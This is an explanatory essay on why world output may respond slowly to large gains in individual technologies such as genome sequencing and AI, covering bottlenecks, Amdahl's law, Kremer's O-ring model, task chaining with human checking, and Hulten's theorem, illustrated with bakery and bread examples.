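# Why world output may respond slowly to gains in individual technologies

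## What does it mean for output to respond slowly to a technology?

A technology's effect on economic output is the difference between what an economy produces with it and what the same economy would produce without it. Output responds slowly when a very large improvement in the technology makes only a small difference, or takes decades to make a large one. Economists have argued about such cases since at least 1987, when the growth theorist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the argument.

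The cost of sequencing one human genome, for example, fell about 190,000-fold, from roughly $95 million in September 2001 to about $500 in 2022, according to DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing power doubles every two years, would have given a little over a thousandfold improvement in the same time. Yet Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth in the United States has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years. Nobody could tell from a chart of American output alone that sequencing took off in 2008, when the big laboratories changed to a new generation of machines. Perhaps this is unsurprising, since few people buy genomes, but the blog Conversable Economist (2026) describes much the same pattern for computing power, which nearly everybody uses.

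### The terms

Real GDP is the value of all the final goods and services an economy produces in a period, after removing the effect of price changes. If a bakery sells 1,000 cakes both last year and this year, but raises its price from $30 to $33, its revenue rises by 10% while its contribution to real GDP stays the same. World GDP is the total for all countries. It grew by 3.5% in 2025, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects it to grow by 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

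GDP counts only final goods and services so that the eggs in a cake aren't counted twice. The value added at each stage of production is its sales minus the cost of inputs bought from others. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) also uses a cake to explain this. If the cake sells for $30 and the ingredients cost $12, the baker's value added is $18, and the other $12 is value added by the farmer, the miller and their suppliers. Value added across all industries sums to GDP.

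Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital. A bakery that makes 5% more cakes with the same staff and ovens has raised its TFP by 5%. If it buys another oven to make the extra cakes, it has mostly used more capital. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS 2026) measures TFP by dividing an index of real output by an index of combined inputs. In American private business in 2025, output grew by 2.6% and combined inputs by 1.7%, which left TFP growth of 0.8% after rounding. Better technology should raise TFP, but because TFP is a remainder, it also reflects other changes, such as capital and workers moving to places where they produce less.

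A task is one step of production that a person or a machine can do. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives the example of tilling soil, which farmers once did by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Automation means using capital instead of labour to do the same task.

The cost share of a task, s, is the fraction of total cost (or of GDP) spent on it. If the bakery spends $3 of every $30 on icing, s is 0.1. The improvement factor, g, is how many times more productive the task becomes. If a machine can ice ten cakes with the resources that one cake used to take, g is 10.

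The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily one task or input can replace another. Formally, it is the percentage change in the ratio in which buyers use two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Butter and margarine are substitutes, with σ above 1, because a small difference in price leads many shoppers to switch. Icing and baking are complements, with σ below 1, because a cake still needs baking however cheap icing gets.

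Whether σ is below or above 1 determines whether an input's share of costs shrinks or grows when its price falls. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the price of icing falls by 10% relative to everything else. Bakeries then use only about 5% more icing relative to everything else, so they spend less on it and its cost share shrinks. Jones and Tonetti assume that σ is below 1 for tasks in general, which implies that even an infinite amount of some tasks leaves total output finite, because the scarce tasks limit it. They call these limiting tasks "weak links", but a more common word is bottleneck, meaning an essential task that improves slowly and so limits total output.

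### Four explanations that people often run together

There are at least four explanations for why a 190,000-fold improvement in sequencing would do so little to GDP. All of them are partly true, which makes them easy to confuse, but they lead to different expectations about AI.

**The technology is a small part of cost.** Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if every task software now does became infinitely productive, GDP would rise by only about 2% when σ is 0.5, and by less when σ is lower. Similarly, the IMF (2025) notes that the industries using steam engines were at first too small a part of the economy to drive dramatic productivity growth. If this is why output responds slowly, a technology should matter more as it gains more uses, and AI's effect on output should depend on how much of the economy's work it can do. *The Projected Impact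 of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) estimates that 40% of American labour income goes to work that generative AI (systems that produce text, code or images) could potentially automate. If this explanation were the only one, AI should raise output much more than sequencing did.

**Other steps limit the result.** The price of a genome leaves out much of what a doctor needs. NHGRI, the US genome research institute that collects the figures, excludes the cost of assembling the sequence, identifying variants and interpreting the results. Jones makes the same point about computers, which invert matrices at enormous speed while people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Other steps can limit output even when the improved step is a large share of costs. If icing were half of a bakery's costs, a free icing machine would still not produce one more cake while the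 ovens were full. The bakery would first have to move the freed money and workers into baking, which economists call reallocation. Raising output therefore requires putting more resources into the slow tasks or finding machines that can do them. For AI, this predicts that further progress at things it already does well would add less and less, and that the large gains would come only when it could do the rest.

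**Adoption takes years.** The IMF observes that steam meant moving workers into factories and electricity meant redesigning production lines. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn't Technology Sped Up Productivity?* describes the business processes, managerial experience and training that firms have to build before they benefit from a new technology. Jones reckons that electricity and computers each changed the economy over about 50 years. Arnon's comparison of the personal computer, the internet and similar technologies suggests that 40% to 50% of workers use such a technology by the end of its first decade, after which adoption slows sharply. The remedy for slow adoption is time, along with spending on reorganisation. If delay is the main problem, output should keep rising for years because of AI models that already exist, even if no better model ever appears. This differs from the bottleneck prediction,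 and the difference could in principle be checked.

**The statistics leave out part of the gain.** GDP counts the sequencing of a genome at the price the laboratory charges, even if the result ends a family's ten-year search for a diagnosis. Many phone apps are free and add very little to GDP, however many hours people spend on them. If this explains the slow response, only measurement needs fixing, and AI could already be making people considerably better off without raising measured GDP. However, *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019) cites four studies, using different methods and data, which found that mismeasurement was not the main cause of the productivity slowdown that began in the mid-2000s. Earlier technologies also had unmeasured benefits, so unmeasured benefits today do not by themselves explain a slowdown.

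Brynjolfsson and colleagues also listed four explanations, but divided them differently. They wanted to explain why growth in American output per hour had fallen from 2.8% a year in 1995–2004 to 1.3% in 2005–2016 while AI was making striking advances. Their list, like this one, includes mismeasurement and delay. It combines smallness and bottlenecks under "false hopes", which covers any technology that matters in a few sectors but never has much effect on total output. That category seems too coarse here, because a bottleneck can ease, in which case the hopes were early rather than false.

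The remaining explanation in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* is that a few firms capture the gains and rivals waste resources fighting over them. Targeted advertising and automated trading, two of the most profitable uses of AI at the time, largely fit this description, since one firm's win is often another's loss. The paper treats the evidence for this explanation as suggestive but not decisive. Its working-paper version names delay as probably the biggest contributor to the paradox.

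### A higher level or a faster growth rate

Talk of AI "boosting growth" can mean a one-time increase in the level of output or a lasting rise in its growth rate. Suppose a technology makes an economy 10% more productive, once, and the gain takes ten years to spread. Growth is then about one percentage point a year higher for those ten years, after which it returns to its earlier rate. The economy stays permanently 10% larger than it would have been. If the growth rate itself rises for good, the gap keeps widening because the gain compounds. In the table, each economy starts at 100.

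| Year | Growth of 2% a year | The same, plus a one-time 10% gain spread over ten years | Growth of 3% a year, permanently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 122 | 134 | 134 |
| 20 | 149 | 163 | 181 |
| 50 | 269 | 296 | 438 |

The last two columns are indistinguishable for the first ten years, so a decade of faster growth is weak evidence that growth has become permanently faster.

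Arnon's projection for the United States is an example of a one-time gain. It multiplies the share of GDP in the tasks that AI affects, the cost saving on those tasks, and how much of the possible adoption has happened so far. Arnon assumes that 23% of the 40% of the economy exposed to AI will be worth automating. That is just under 10% of GDP, rising to around 15% over two decades. Savings on labour costs in those tasks start at about 25% and climb to 40%. In the projection, AI makes GDP 1.5% higher by 2035, nearly 3% higher by 2055 and 3.7% higher by 2075. The boost to annual growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032, then fades to less than 0.04 points. This small boost remains because the industries most exposed to AI also tend to grow faster.

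That calculation builds in both a small effect and a delay. It has no separate term for bottlenecks. Arnon also leaves out new products and any effect of AI on innovation. Innovation is the most likely route to permanently faster growth, because a technology that speeds up the invention of further technologies can keep adding to growth long after everyone has adopted it. Whether AI will do this is probably the largest source of disagreement about the numbers.

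The distinction also affects how to interpret the long 2% growth trend. Jones suggests that inventions such as electricity, antibiotics and the internet may have kept growth from slowing down, so the steady trend need not mean that they made no difference. The trend would then be a series of one-time gains, each arriving as the last one runs out, and AI might be the next.

### The claim to test

An AI has general capability if it can do essentially every task that people do for pay, using robots where needed. General cognitive capability excludes physical work. An AI that could do everything a lawyer or an accountant does at a desk, but could not rewire an old house, might have general cognitive capability but would not have general capability.

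The claim is that AI will move world output only after it reaches general capability. If "move" means any effect at all, a very small gain would refute the claim, if anyone could detect it. Arnon's peak effect of 0.2 percentage points a year is half the size of the drop in world growth that the IMF expects from 2025 to 2026, when its forecasts assume that oil prices rise by nearly 41%. If "move" means explosive growth, often defined as 30% a year or more, the claim is much easier to defend but less informative. A definition between these two is a sustained rise in world growth, clearly above the usual fluctuations. Such a rise while people still did many essential tasks would be strong evidence against the claim.

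The claim that output responds slowly is about the effects of using AI. Demand for AI equipment also raises GDP in the countries that make it, whether or not the AI makes anyone more productive. The IMF credits the AI boom with offsetting some of the damage from higher oil and gas prices in 2026, but the benefits are uneven, with the United States and China accounting for more than three-quarters of net import demand for chips and other AI equipment.

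Of the four explanations, only bottlenecks support this claim, and even there the wording varies. Jones expects growth to accelerate once "the vast majority of the weak links" are gone. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth rises slowly long before that, but explodes only when the last weak links go. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI developers over future growth to how seriously each side takes these constraints. The other three explanations don't support the claim. If smallness is the reason, output should rise gradually as AI takes on more tasks, with nothing special about the last few. If delay is the reason, AI could become generally capable well before growth jumps. Mismeasurement would make the claim hard to test.

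## Why can speeding up one stage leave the finished product almost unchanged?

A bakery makes each cake in ten stages, from weighing the flour to boxing the finished cake. Each stage takes six minutes of one person's time, so a cake takes an hour of labour. The bakery then buys a machine that ices cakes ten times faster (g = 10). How much more it can produce depends on how the stages fit together and on what the staff do with the time they save.

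### Capacity

Suppose that ten people stand at ten stations and nobody can do anyone else's job. Each station can handle ten cakes an hour, so the bakery finishes ten cakes an hour. The icing station could now handle 100, but only ten cakes an hour reach it. The bakery still finishes ten, and the machine stands idle for 54 minutes of every hour. A line like this produces at the rate of its slowest stage:

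output per hour = the smallest of r₁, r₂, …, r₁₀

where each r is the number of cakes that one stage can handle in an hour. Economists call this a Leontief technology, which means that the inputs combine in fixed proportions and more of one is useless without more of the rest.

If a bakery's icing station can handle only five cakes an hour while the other stations can handle ten, a machine that ices cakes ten times as fast would double the bakery's output. But icing only had to become twice as fast for that, so the rest of the improvement would add nothing.

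A stage can be slow because few people can do it. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, model an economy in which AI tools change what people can do with their existing skills, and workers move between tasks as wages change. In this model, productivity is especially sensitive to tasks that few workers do. If only one person in the bakery can run the oven, a tool that lets a colleague run it too may increase the number of cakes more than any icing machine would.

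### Time and cost

Now suppose everyone can do every job and there is plenty of equipment. Ten people supply 600 minutes of work an hour. With the machine, a cake takes 54.6 minutes of labour instead of 60, so the bakery makes 11 cakes an hour instead of ten. If icing took no time, a cake would take 54 minutes and the bakery would make 11.1 an hour.

Computer scientists know this calculation as Amdahl's law. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can run on many processors at once. Let s be the share of total time that goes to the improved stage. If the whole job used to take 1 unit of time, the other stages still take 1 − s and the improved stage now takes s/g. The whole job is therefore faster by a factor of

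1 / ((1 − s) + s/g)

The formula also works for costs, with s as the cost share, as long as the prices of the other stages stay the same.

| Share of the job that improves (s) | Twice as fast | 10 times | 100 times | Free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |

In the top row, the first tenfold improvement brings almost all of the possible gain. After that, icing takes about 1% of the time needed for a cake, so making it instant would save only about another 1%. If one stage in ten improved 190,000-fold, as genome sequencing did, the product would be about 0.01% cheaper than if that stage had improved a thousandfold.

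By the same arithmetic, output rises more with each additional stage that stops needing labour. Each saves six minutes, but the first cuts the labour in a cake from 60 minutes to 54, which raises output by 11%, while the ninth cuts it from 12 minutes to six, which doubles output. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans quotes a May 2026 remark by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". By Amdahl's law, such a worker could produce up to ten times as much, compared with up to five times if AI automated 80% of the job.

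### Quality

A stage can also go wrong. The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and it exploded because one of them, a seal called an O-ring, malfunctioned in cold weather. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) builds a model of production around cases like this.

In the model, the quality of a stage, q, is the share of the product's full value that survives the stage on average. A q of 0.95 could mean that a worker does the job perfectly 95% of the time and ruins the product the other 5%. It could also mean that the worker always makes a small mistake that takes 5% off the value. Leaving aside capital, expected output is

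n × B × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where n is the number of stages, with one worker at each, and B is output per worker when nobody makes mistakes.

If all ten stages of the cake have a quality of 99%, the average cake keeps 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, of its full value. If icing drops to 50% and the other stages stay at 99%, the cake keeps only 46%, even though the average quality of the ten stages is still 94%. Perfecting the other nine stages would raise the cake's value only to 50%, while bringing icing back to 99% would return it to about 90%.

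The formula multiplies the quality of each stage, not its speed. A machine that ices cakes a thousand times faster but just as badly doesn't improve any of them. Kremer also assumes that firms can't make up for low quality by hiring more people, so two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one. And a stage already at 99% quality can add only about 1% more, however good the technology gets.

The gain from improving one stage depends on how well the others are done. Raising icing from 50% to 99% adds 45 percentage points of the cake's full value if the other nine stages are at 99%, but less than seven points if they are at 80%. A firm that fixes one stage while the rest are still poor may therefore see little extra revenue, and may wrongly conclude that the stage didn't matter.

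The timing of a mistake also matters. In one version of Kremer's model, workers notice a ruined product and stop working on it. He gives the example of Rembrandt, whose assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before he did the face and hands. Suppose one stage of making the cake fails half the time and the others never fail. If weighing the flour is the unreliable stage, a good cake takes an average of 66 minutes of labour, because the bakery only has to repeat the weighing, which it does twice on average per good cake. If boxing is the unreliable stage and each failure crushes the cake, the average is two hours.

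Kremer wrote the model to explain why incomes differ so much between countries, not to predict the effects of automation. His evidence is a list of broad patterns that fit the model, such as secretaries earning more at investment banks than at retail banks. He accepts that each pattern could have other causes. Multiplying qualities together is plausible for a space shuttle, but clearly too harsh for products where buyers hardly notice one poor feature.

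### What workers do with the time they save

In Kremer's model, the quality of each stage is fixed. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) let quality depend on how long a worker spends on each task. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better, which they call the focus mechanism. In one of Gans's examples, a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents can take more care over strategy.

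*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* models a worker who has h hours for n tasks, where the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it. The worker spends h/n hours on each task, but if machines take over k of them, the worker can spend h/(n − k) hours on each of the rest. Output is still the product of all the qualities.

If a machine takes over one of a worker's ten tasks, the worker has 11% more time for each of the other nine. If the machine does its task as well as the worker did, those nine tasks each get 11% better, and the nine gains multiply to 2.58, so output rises by 158%. Output rises even if the machine is only 40% as good as the worker was.

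Automating one stage in ten can add nothing, about 11% or about 158%, depending on what the firm does with the saved time and how much that time is worth. The 158% figure seems far too high for most work because it assumes that quality rises in proportion to time, without limit. Spending 11% longer on a cake, for example, rarely makes it 11% better. If the other nine stages were already at 99% of their maximum quality, the extra time would add at most 9.5%. The focus mechanism, in which workers spend the saved time on the remaining stages, is probably strongest in work such as diagnosis or negotiation, where people rarely have enough time to do their best.

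Automating one task also changes the return to automating others. In the same ten-task example, suppose renting a machine costs as much as the worker's original output was worth. When machines are 69.1% as good as the worker originally was, renting one or two would lose money, but renting three would be barely profitable. As machines gradually improve, the firm therefore goes straight from renting none to renting three, which Gans and Goldfarb call bundled adoption.

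This result comes from a model, and Gans lists "evidence of lumpy implementation" among the data researchers still need to collect. A firm that gained little from one AI tool may have learned less than it thinks about what it would gain from three.

Trammell's *Workflows and Automation* reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Doing one task often makes people better at related ones, so workers may keep doing some tasks that a machine could do as practice for tasks that it can't. Automating the first few tasks in a related group therefore has little or no effect on output, and automating the rest has a larger effect.

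### Checking work and handing it over

Someone usually has to check what an AI produces, and checking takes time even if the AI is instant. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) studies a firm that must complete a fixed sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or an AI can attempt it while a person checks each attempt until one succeeds. The AI can also do several adjoining steps in a row, which the paper calls a chain, with a person checking only the final result. For example, a data scientist might ask an AI to find the data, analyse them and draft a report, and then check only the report.

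The human time that a chain takes, on average, is

time to check the last step once / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₖ)

where each q is now the chance that the AI gets a step right. The probabilities multiply, as in Kremer's model, because one error spoils the chain. But the firm pays for one check per attempt instead of k. The formula assumes that running the AI again costs nothing and that checking a long chain takes no longer than checking its last step. The second assumption seems optimistic for a report whose errors may go back to the data. Demirer and colleagues argue that the logic would survive some extra checking time for each step, provided it were less than the step would take on its own.

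This makes AI most useful on steps that are next to each other. One of the paper's examples has four steps, with times that can be read as minutes. Two of the steps suit AI fairly well. Each takes eight minutes to do by hand or six to check when AI does it, and the AI succeeds 70% of the time. The other two suit it badly. Each takes six minutes by hand or three and a half to check, and the AI succeeds 30% of the time.

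If the two kinds of step alternate, the firm uses no AI, because even a suitable step would take 6/0.7, or 8.6 minutes, with AI, which is slower than doing it by hand. The whole job takes 28 minutes. If the two suitable steps are side by side, the AI can do both with one check. Together they take 6/0.49, or 12.2 minutes, instead of 16, so changing only the order of the steps cuts the whole job to 24.2 minutes.

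Chaining can even make it worthwhile to give an AI a step that it usually gets wrong. In another example, a task has three steps, and the AI succeeds at the middle one only 30% of the time. If each step goes to the human or the AI, depending on which is better at that step on its own, the task takes 35.4 minutes of human time. If the AI does all three steps, the task takes 15.6 minutes of human time, mainly because nobody has to do or check the first step, which would take a person 25 minutes either way.

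Small improvements in AI can abruptly change how work is arranged. In a two-step example, doing everything by hand takes 14 minutes, and one step is much harder for the AI than the other. AI quality runs from 0 to 1. Below 0.5, the firm uses no AI, so improvements save no time. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, the AI does only the easier step, and human time falls gradually to about 10.3 minutes. Above that, the firm chains both steps, and human time falls to four minutes as quality approaches 1, a larger saving than the rise from 0.5 to 0.92 produced.

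The two arrangements take equally long at 0.92, so human time doesn't jump there. But each small improvement just above that threshold saves nearly 30 times as much time as one just below it.

Passing work from one person to another takes time too. In a three-task example from the paper, the cheapest way to divide the work among employees costs 9 units if handovers take no time and 18 if they do. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) attributes this cost to the next worker having to reconstruct what the last one did. A faster tool for a single task doesn't shorten the handovers, although Demirer and colleagues think AI could shorten them, for example by summarising what has been done.

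### Does AI use follow this pattern?

Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions on two sets of data. One covers 872 American occupations from O*NET, a government database that lists the tasks in each job. O*NET doesn't give the order of the tasks, so they asked a language model for the most reasonable order. The other covers 525 business processes with 13,482 steps, in an order recorded by practitioners. For both, they used human ratings of which tasks AI could speed up by at least half, and records from millions of conversations of which tasks people used Anthropic's Claude for.

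| Prediction | Occupations | Business processes |
|---|---|---|
| Steps done with AI come in runs | Average run of 1.45 steps, longer than in random rearrangements | Average run of 1.16 steps, also longer than in random rearrangements |
| A step is more likely to use AI if the step next to it does | 11 percentage points more likely, or 4 to 6 points with controls for the type of job or activity | Not tested, because too few similar steps could be compared |
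| People use AI less where suitable steps are scattered | No detectable effect | AI use lower by 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations for each standard deviation of scattering |

The second result comes from comparing similar tasks in different occupations, with 10,708 tasks in the main version. With the controls, whether AI did a step two places away made no detectable difference. That fits with the runs being short. If the average run is 1.45 steps long, at least 55% of runs must be a single step.

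The evidence for scattering is mixed. Demirer and colleagues reported the effect across occupations in the February 2026 version of their paper, but they no longer find it there in the October version. They suggest that it shows up only where someone has recorded the real order of the steps. This explanation is reasonable, but the business-process data are also weak because the ratings and usage records were for O*NET tasks, so the researchers had to match each business step to the most similar task. After matching, only 4% of the steps counted as done with AI.

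They describe all three results as associations, not proof of cause. Neighbouring tasks may resemble each other in ways the controls miss. The tests also measure where people use AI, not how much firms produce. The results give some support to the idea that neighbouring steps matter, but the jump in gains from better AI remains a prediction.

### What a single firm can expect

On these models, a firm that automates one stage after another should gain little at first, then a lot when it automates the last stage holding back output. The firm also has much more reason to automate the last task in a job than the earlier ones. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives an example in which automating a task costs $10 million. If 19 other tasks in the job still need a person, the firm has to keep paying that person. If the task is the only one left, automating it saves the whole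 wage.

Rinehart (2024) recounts in *To Understand AI Adoption, Focus on the Interdependencies* that inventors had developed automatic telephone switchboards by the 1880s, but the last hand-operated one in the United States closed only in 1991. He cites research by Feigenbaum and Gross, who found that nearly every other activity at AT&T depended on how operators switched calls. The company had to adapt both itself and the machines before it could automate. Automatic switching was also unprofitable in small markets, so interdependence explains only part of the delay.

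The prediction that speeding up one stage will barely change output can fail because a firm may not have to do every stage itself. A bakery with slow icing can buy cakes that another firm has already iced. Kremer's version with successive stages allows for this, since each stage can belong to a separate firm. Buying iced cakes removes the bottleneck as long as the supplier has spare capacity, but if every bakery in town does the same, the supplier becomes the new bottleneck.

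A firm can also drop a stage. The bakery could sell plain cakes, or let customers bring their own boxes. Demirer and colleagues hold the list of stages fixed, so their model can't show how often this happens. Firms may also redesign the whole process, as factories eventually did to use electricity. The more easily a firm can make any of these changes, the sooner its output should respond, because it should have less need to wait until AI can do the hardest stage.

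Limited demand can also keep output from rising. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* describes ten workers who each make one calculator a day. If each becomes able to make ten, but people still want only ten calculators a day, the firm needs only one worker and still makes ten a day. Any gain in total output then depends on what the other nine workers do next.

Even if each firm's gains come in jumps, total output may not jump. Demirer and colleagues show that, under further assumptions, many firms that each use inputs in fixed proportions add up to an economy in which inputs can partly replace one another, with σ below 1. Firms differ in how well they can use AI, so it becomes worthwhile for more of them as it gets cheaper to use. If they start using it at different times, total output could rise quite smoothly.

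## How much does a small improvement in one industry add to total output?

Industries buy from one another, so an improvement in one of them reaches the public partly through the products of others. A better flour mill makes bread cheaper even if bakers change nothing. For a small improvement in an economy with efficient markets, economists can calculate the effect on total output without mapping every supply chain. A 1% productivity gain in an industry raises total output by 1% times the ratio of the industry's sales to GDP. This ratio is called the industry's Domar weight, after Evsey Domar, who proposed it in 1961. *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs* (Hulten, 1978) proved the result, which is now known as Hulten's theorem.

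If several industries improve at once, their contributions add up:

growth in total output = λ₁a₁ + λ₂a₂ + … + λₙaₙ

where a is an industry's productivity gain and λ is its Domar weight. The formula holds the country's total labour and capital fixed, so all the growth comes from higher TFP.

### Bread in three stages

Suppose an economy produces only bread. A farm grows wheat and sells it to a mill for $20. The mill adds $30 of its own labour and capital and sells flour to a bakery for $50. The bakery adds another $50 and sells the bread for $100, which is the economy's GDP.

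| Stage | Buys | Adds | Sells | Domar weight | Output gain if it gets 1% more from everything it handles | Output gain if it saves 1% of its own labour and capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | $0 | $20 | $20 | 0.2 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Mill | $20 | $30 | $50 | 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Bakery | $50 | $50 | $100 | 1.0 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| All three | $70 | $100 | $170 | 1.7 | 1.7% | 1.0% |

If the mill gets 1% more flour from the same wheat, workers and machines, it can make as much flour as before with about 20 cents less wheat and 30 cents less of its own labour and capital. The farm can then grow less wheat, which frees another 20 cents of labour and capital. In total, 50 cents of labour and capital is freed to make more bread. Making all the bread originally took $100 of labour and capital, so output rises by about 0.5%.

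A faster sifting machine might instead save 1% of the mill's own labour and capital while using just as much wheat per bag of flour. That frees only 30 cents, so output rises by 0.3%. Baqaee and Farhi (2017), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, give the general rule that if a technology makes only one input more productive, the correct weight is spending on that input divided by GDP. Multiplying the 1% saving by the mill's sales would overstate the gain by two-thirds. The same error is easy to make with any technology that mainly saves labour.

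If every stage gets 1% more from everything it handles, output rises by 1.7%. The gain applies three times to the farm's work, because each bag of wheat takes less work to grow, each bag of flour takes less wheat, and each loaf takes less flour. It applies twice to the mill's work and once to the bakery's, so the total is 3 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.7%.

### Long supply chains don't dilute gains

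When the farm becomes 1% more productive, wheat gets 1% cheaper, flour 0.4% cheaper and bread 0.2% cheaper. The saving is 20 cents at every stage, but it becomes a smaller percentage of the price because flour costs more than wheat and bread costs more than flour. The farm's gain adds little to total output because the farm is a small part of the economy, however many stages there are between the farm and the public.

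The Domar weights of a whole economy add up to more than 1, because total sales count wheat again in the sales of flour and bread. Hulten's explanation is that extra output from one industry goes partly to final buyers and partly to other industries, which can then produce more. In the second quarter of 2025, American private industries had sales of about $46.7 trillion at an annual rate, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Gross Output by Industry* (2026). The St. Louis Fed's *Gross Domestic Product* (2025) puts GDP at $30.5 trillion. Dividing sales by GDP gives a total weight of about 1.5 for private industries, and including government would raise it.

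The sum of sales depends on where one firm ends and the next begins. Suppose the mill splits into a grinding company, which sells flour for $35, and a packing company, which sells it on for $50. Total sales rise from $170 to $205, although the bread is the same. A 1% gain at every company now adds 2.05% to total output, but this is a larger improvement than before because the flour passes through an extra company that has become more productive.

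Syrquin (1987), in *Growth accounting with intermediate inputs and the transmission of technical change*, concluded for a similar reason that the magnifying effect of supply chains is "more illusory than real". The same total can be a weighted sum or a weighted average, depending on how one measures each industry's productivity. If the mill gets 1% more flour from the same inputs, this is equivalent to a gain of about 1.67% in what its own labour and capital produce. Multiplying the 1% by the mill's sales share of 0.5 gives 0.5%, as does multiplying the 1.67% by its value-added share of 0.3. Multiplying the 1.67% by the sales share would count part of the gain twice.

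### Why the details of the network drop out

Hulten's proof is mostly accounting. It starts with each industry's productivity growth, which is the growth of its output minus the growth of its inputs, with each input weighted by its share of costs. Weighting by cost shares assumes that firms are competitive. Competitive firms keep buying an input until the last unit adds only as much revenue as it costs, so their spending on an input measures how much their output depends on it.

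Hulten next multiplies each industry's productivity growth by its Domar weight, which turns percentages of the industry's sales into fractions of GDP, and adds up the results. In this sum, wheat is added as the farm's output and subtracted as the mill's input, so the two entries cancel, as do all other sales between firms. The remainder is the growth of final goods minus the growth of labour and capital, which is TFP growth for the whole economy.

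The amount a small improvement adds to total output does not depend on how easily buyers can find substitutes, how complex the supply chains are or how quickly workers can move. Baqaee (2025), in *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*, lists these among the details that one would expect to matter. Cheaper flour, for example, could lead bakers to change their recipes, shoppers to switch from rice to bread and workers to leave the mill for other jobs.

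The reason is the envelope theorem. Near the top of a hill, a small step in any direction barely changes one's height. Similarly, if an economy already uses its resources as well as it can, an hour of work is worth as much in the mill as in the bakery, so moving the hour gains nothing. After a 1% improvement, the hour might be worth 1% more in one place than in the other. If 1% of workers then moved, the extra gain would be at most about 1% of 1%, or 0.01%, far less than the direct gain of 0.5%. *Production Networks* (Carvalho and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2019) uses the envelope theorem to derive the whole result without assuming a particular form for production or tastes.

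The network still determines how large each industry's sales are. The bakery spends 50 cents of every dollar of sales on flour and the mill spends 40 cents of every dollar on wheat, so the farm's Domar weight is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. In a real economy, this calculation would require multiplying the shares along every route from the farm to a final buyer and adding the results, but the farm's sales already give the total. This makes the theorem useful to statistical agencies and forecasters. BEA (2026), for example, publishes accounts with BLS that build up American growth since 1997 from individual industries, and several forecasts of AI's effect on output use the same theorem.

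### When every industry improves

Jones (2010), in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, which appeared in a journal in 2011, uses supply chains to help explain why output per person in the United States was more than 50 times that of Ethiopia or Tanzania. Intermediate goods are products that firms use up in making other products, such as the flour in bread. If every industry becomes 1% more productive, the economy makes 1% more intermediate goods, which raises output again, and so on. When intermediate goods are half of gross output (the total sales of all industries), the successive rounds add up to

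1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

so the 1% gain is worth 2% of GDP. More generally, the multiplier is 1/(1 − m), where m is the intermediate share of gross output. In the bread economy, m is 70/170 and the multiplier is 1.7, which is also the sum of the Domar weights.

Jones found an average intermediate share of 52.6% across 35 countries in about 2000. The share was 47% in the United States, which implies a multiplier of 1.9, and 68% in China, which implies 3.1. Poorer countries didn't have systematically higher or lower shares, so differences in the multiplier can't explain why some countries are poor. But a multiplier of about 2 increases the output lost to any other disadvantage.

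In his example, thieves take half of the steel from the steel plant, half of the cars from the car plant and half of the pizzas from the delivery service that uses the cars. In effect, they have stolen the steel three times. The gains from a technology that helps at every stage compound in the same way.

Jones raises an objection close to Syrquin's: statisticians calculate productivity as a residual, so a twofold difference in one measure is the same as a fourfold difference in another, and the multiplier may not be real. He replies that theft or a tax has a definite size at each firm, so its effect does build up along the supply chain. His reply seems right for technology too, provided that someone has measured the gain at each stage directly. A forecaster who starts from gains in value added has already included the multiplier and shouldn't apply it again.

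A large multiplier creates another problem, which Jones calls the "magic bullet" critique. If small improvements had such large effects, some poor country would presumably have found the right one by now and become rich. Jones answers that inputs are complements, so fixing one problem may achieve little. Instructions for making socks are of little use to a factory that can't import knitting machines, replace broken parts or rely on its electricity supply.

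The same paper includes both amplification through supply chains and damping through bottlenecks. The two are compatible because the multiplier of 2 applies to an improvement at every stage, while bottlenecks limit how much a large improvement in a few places can raise total output.

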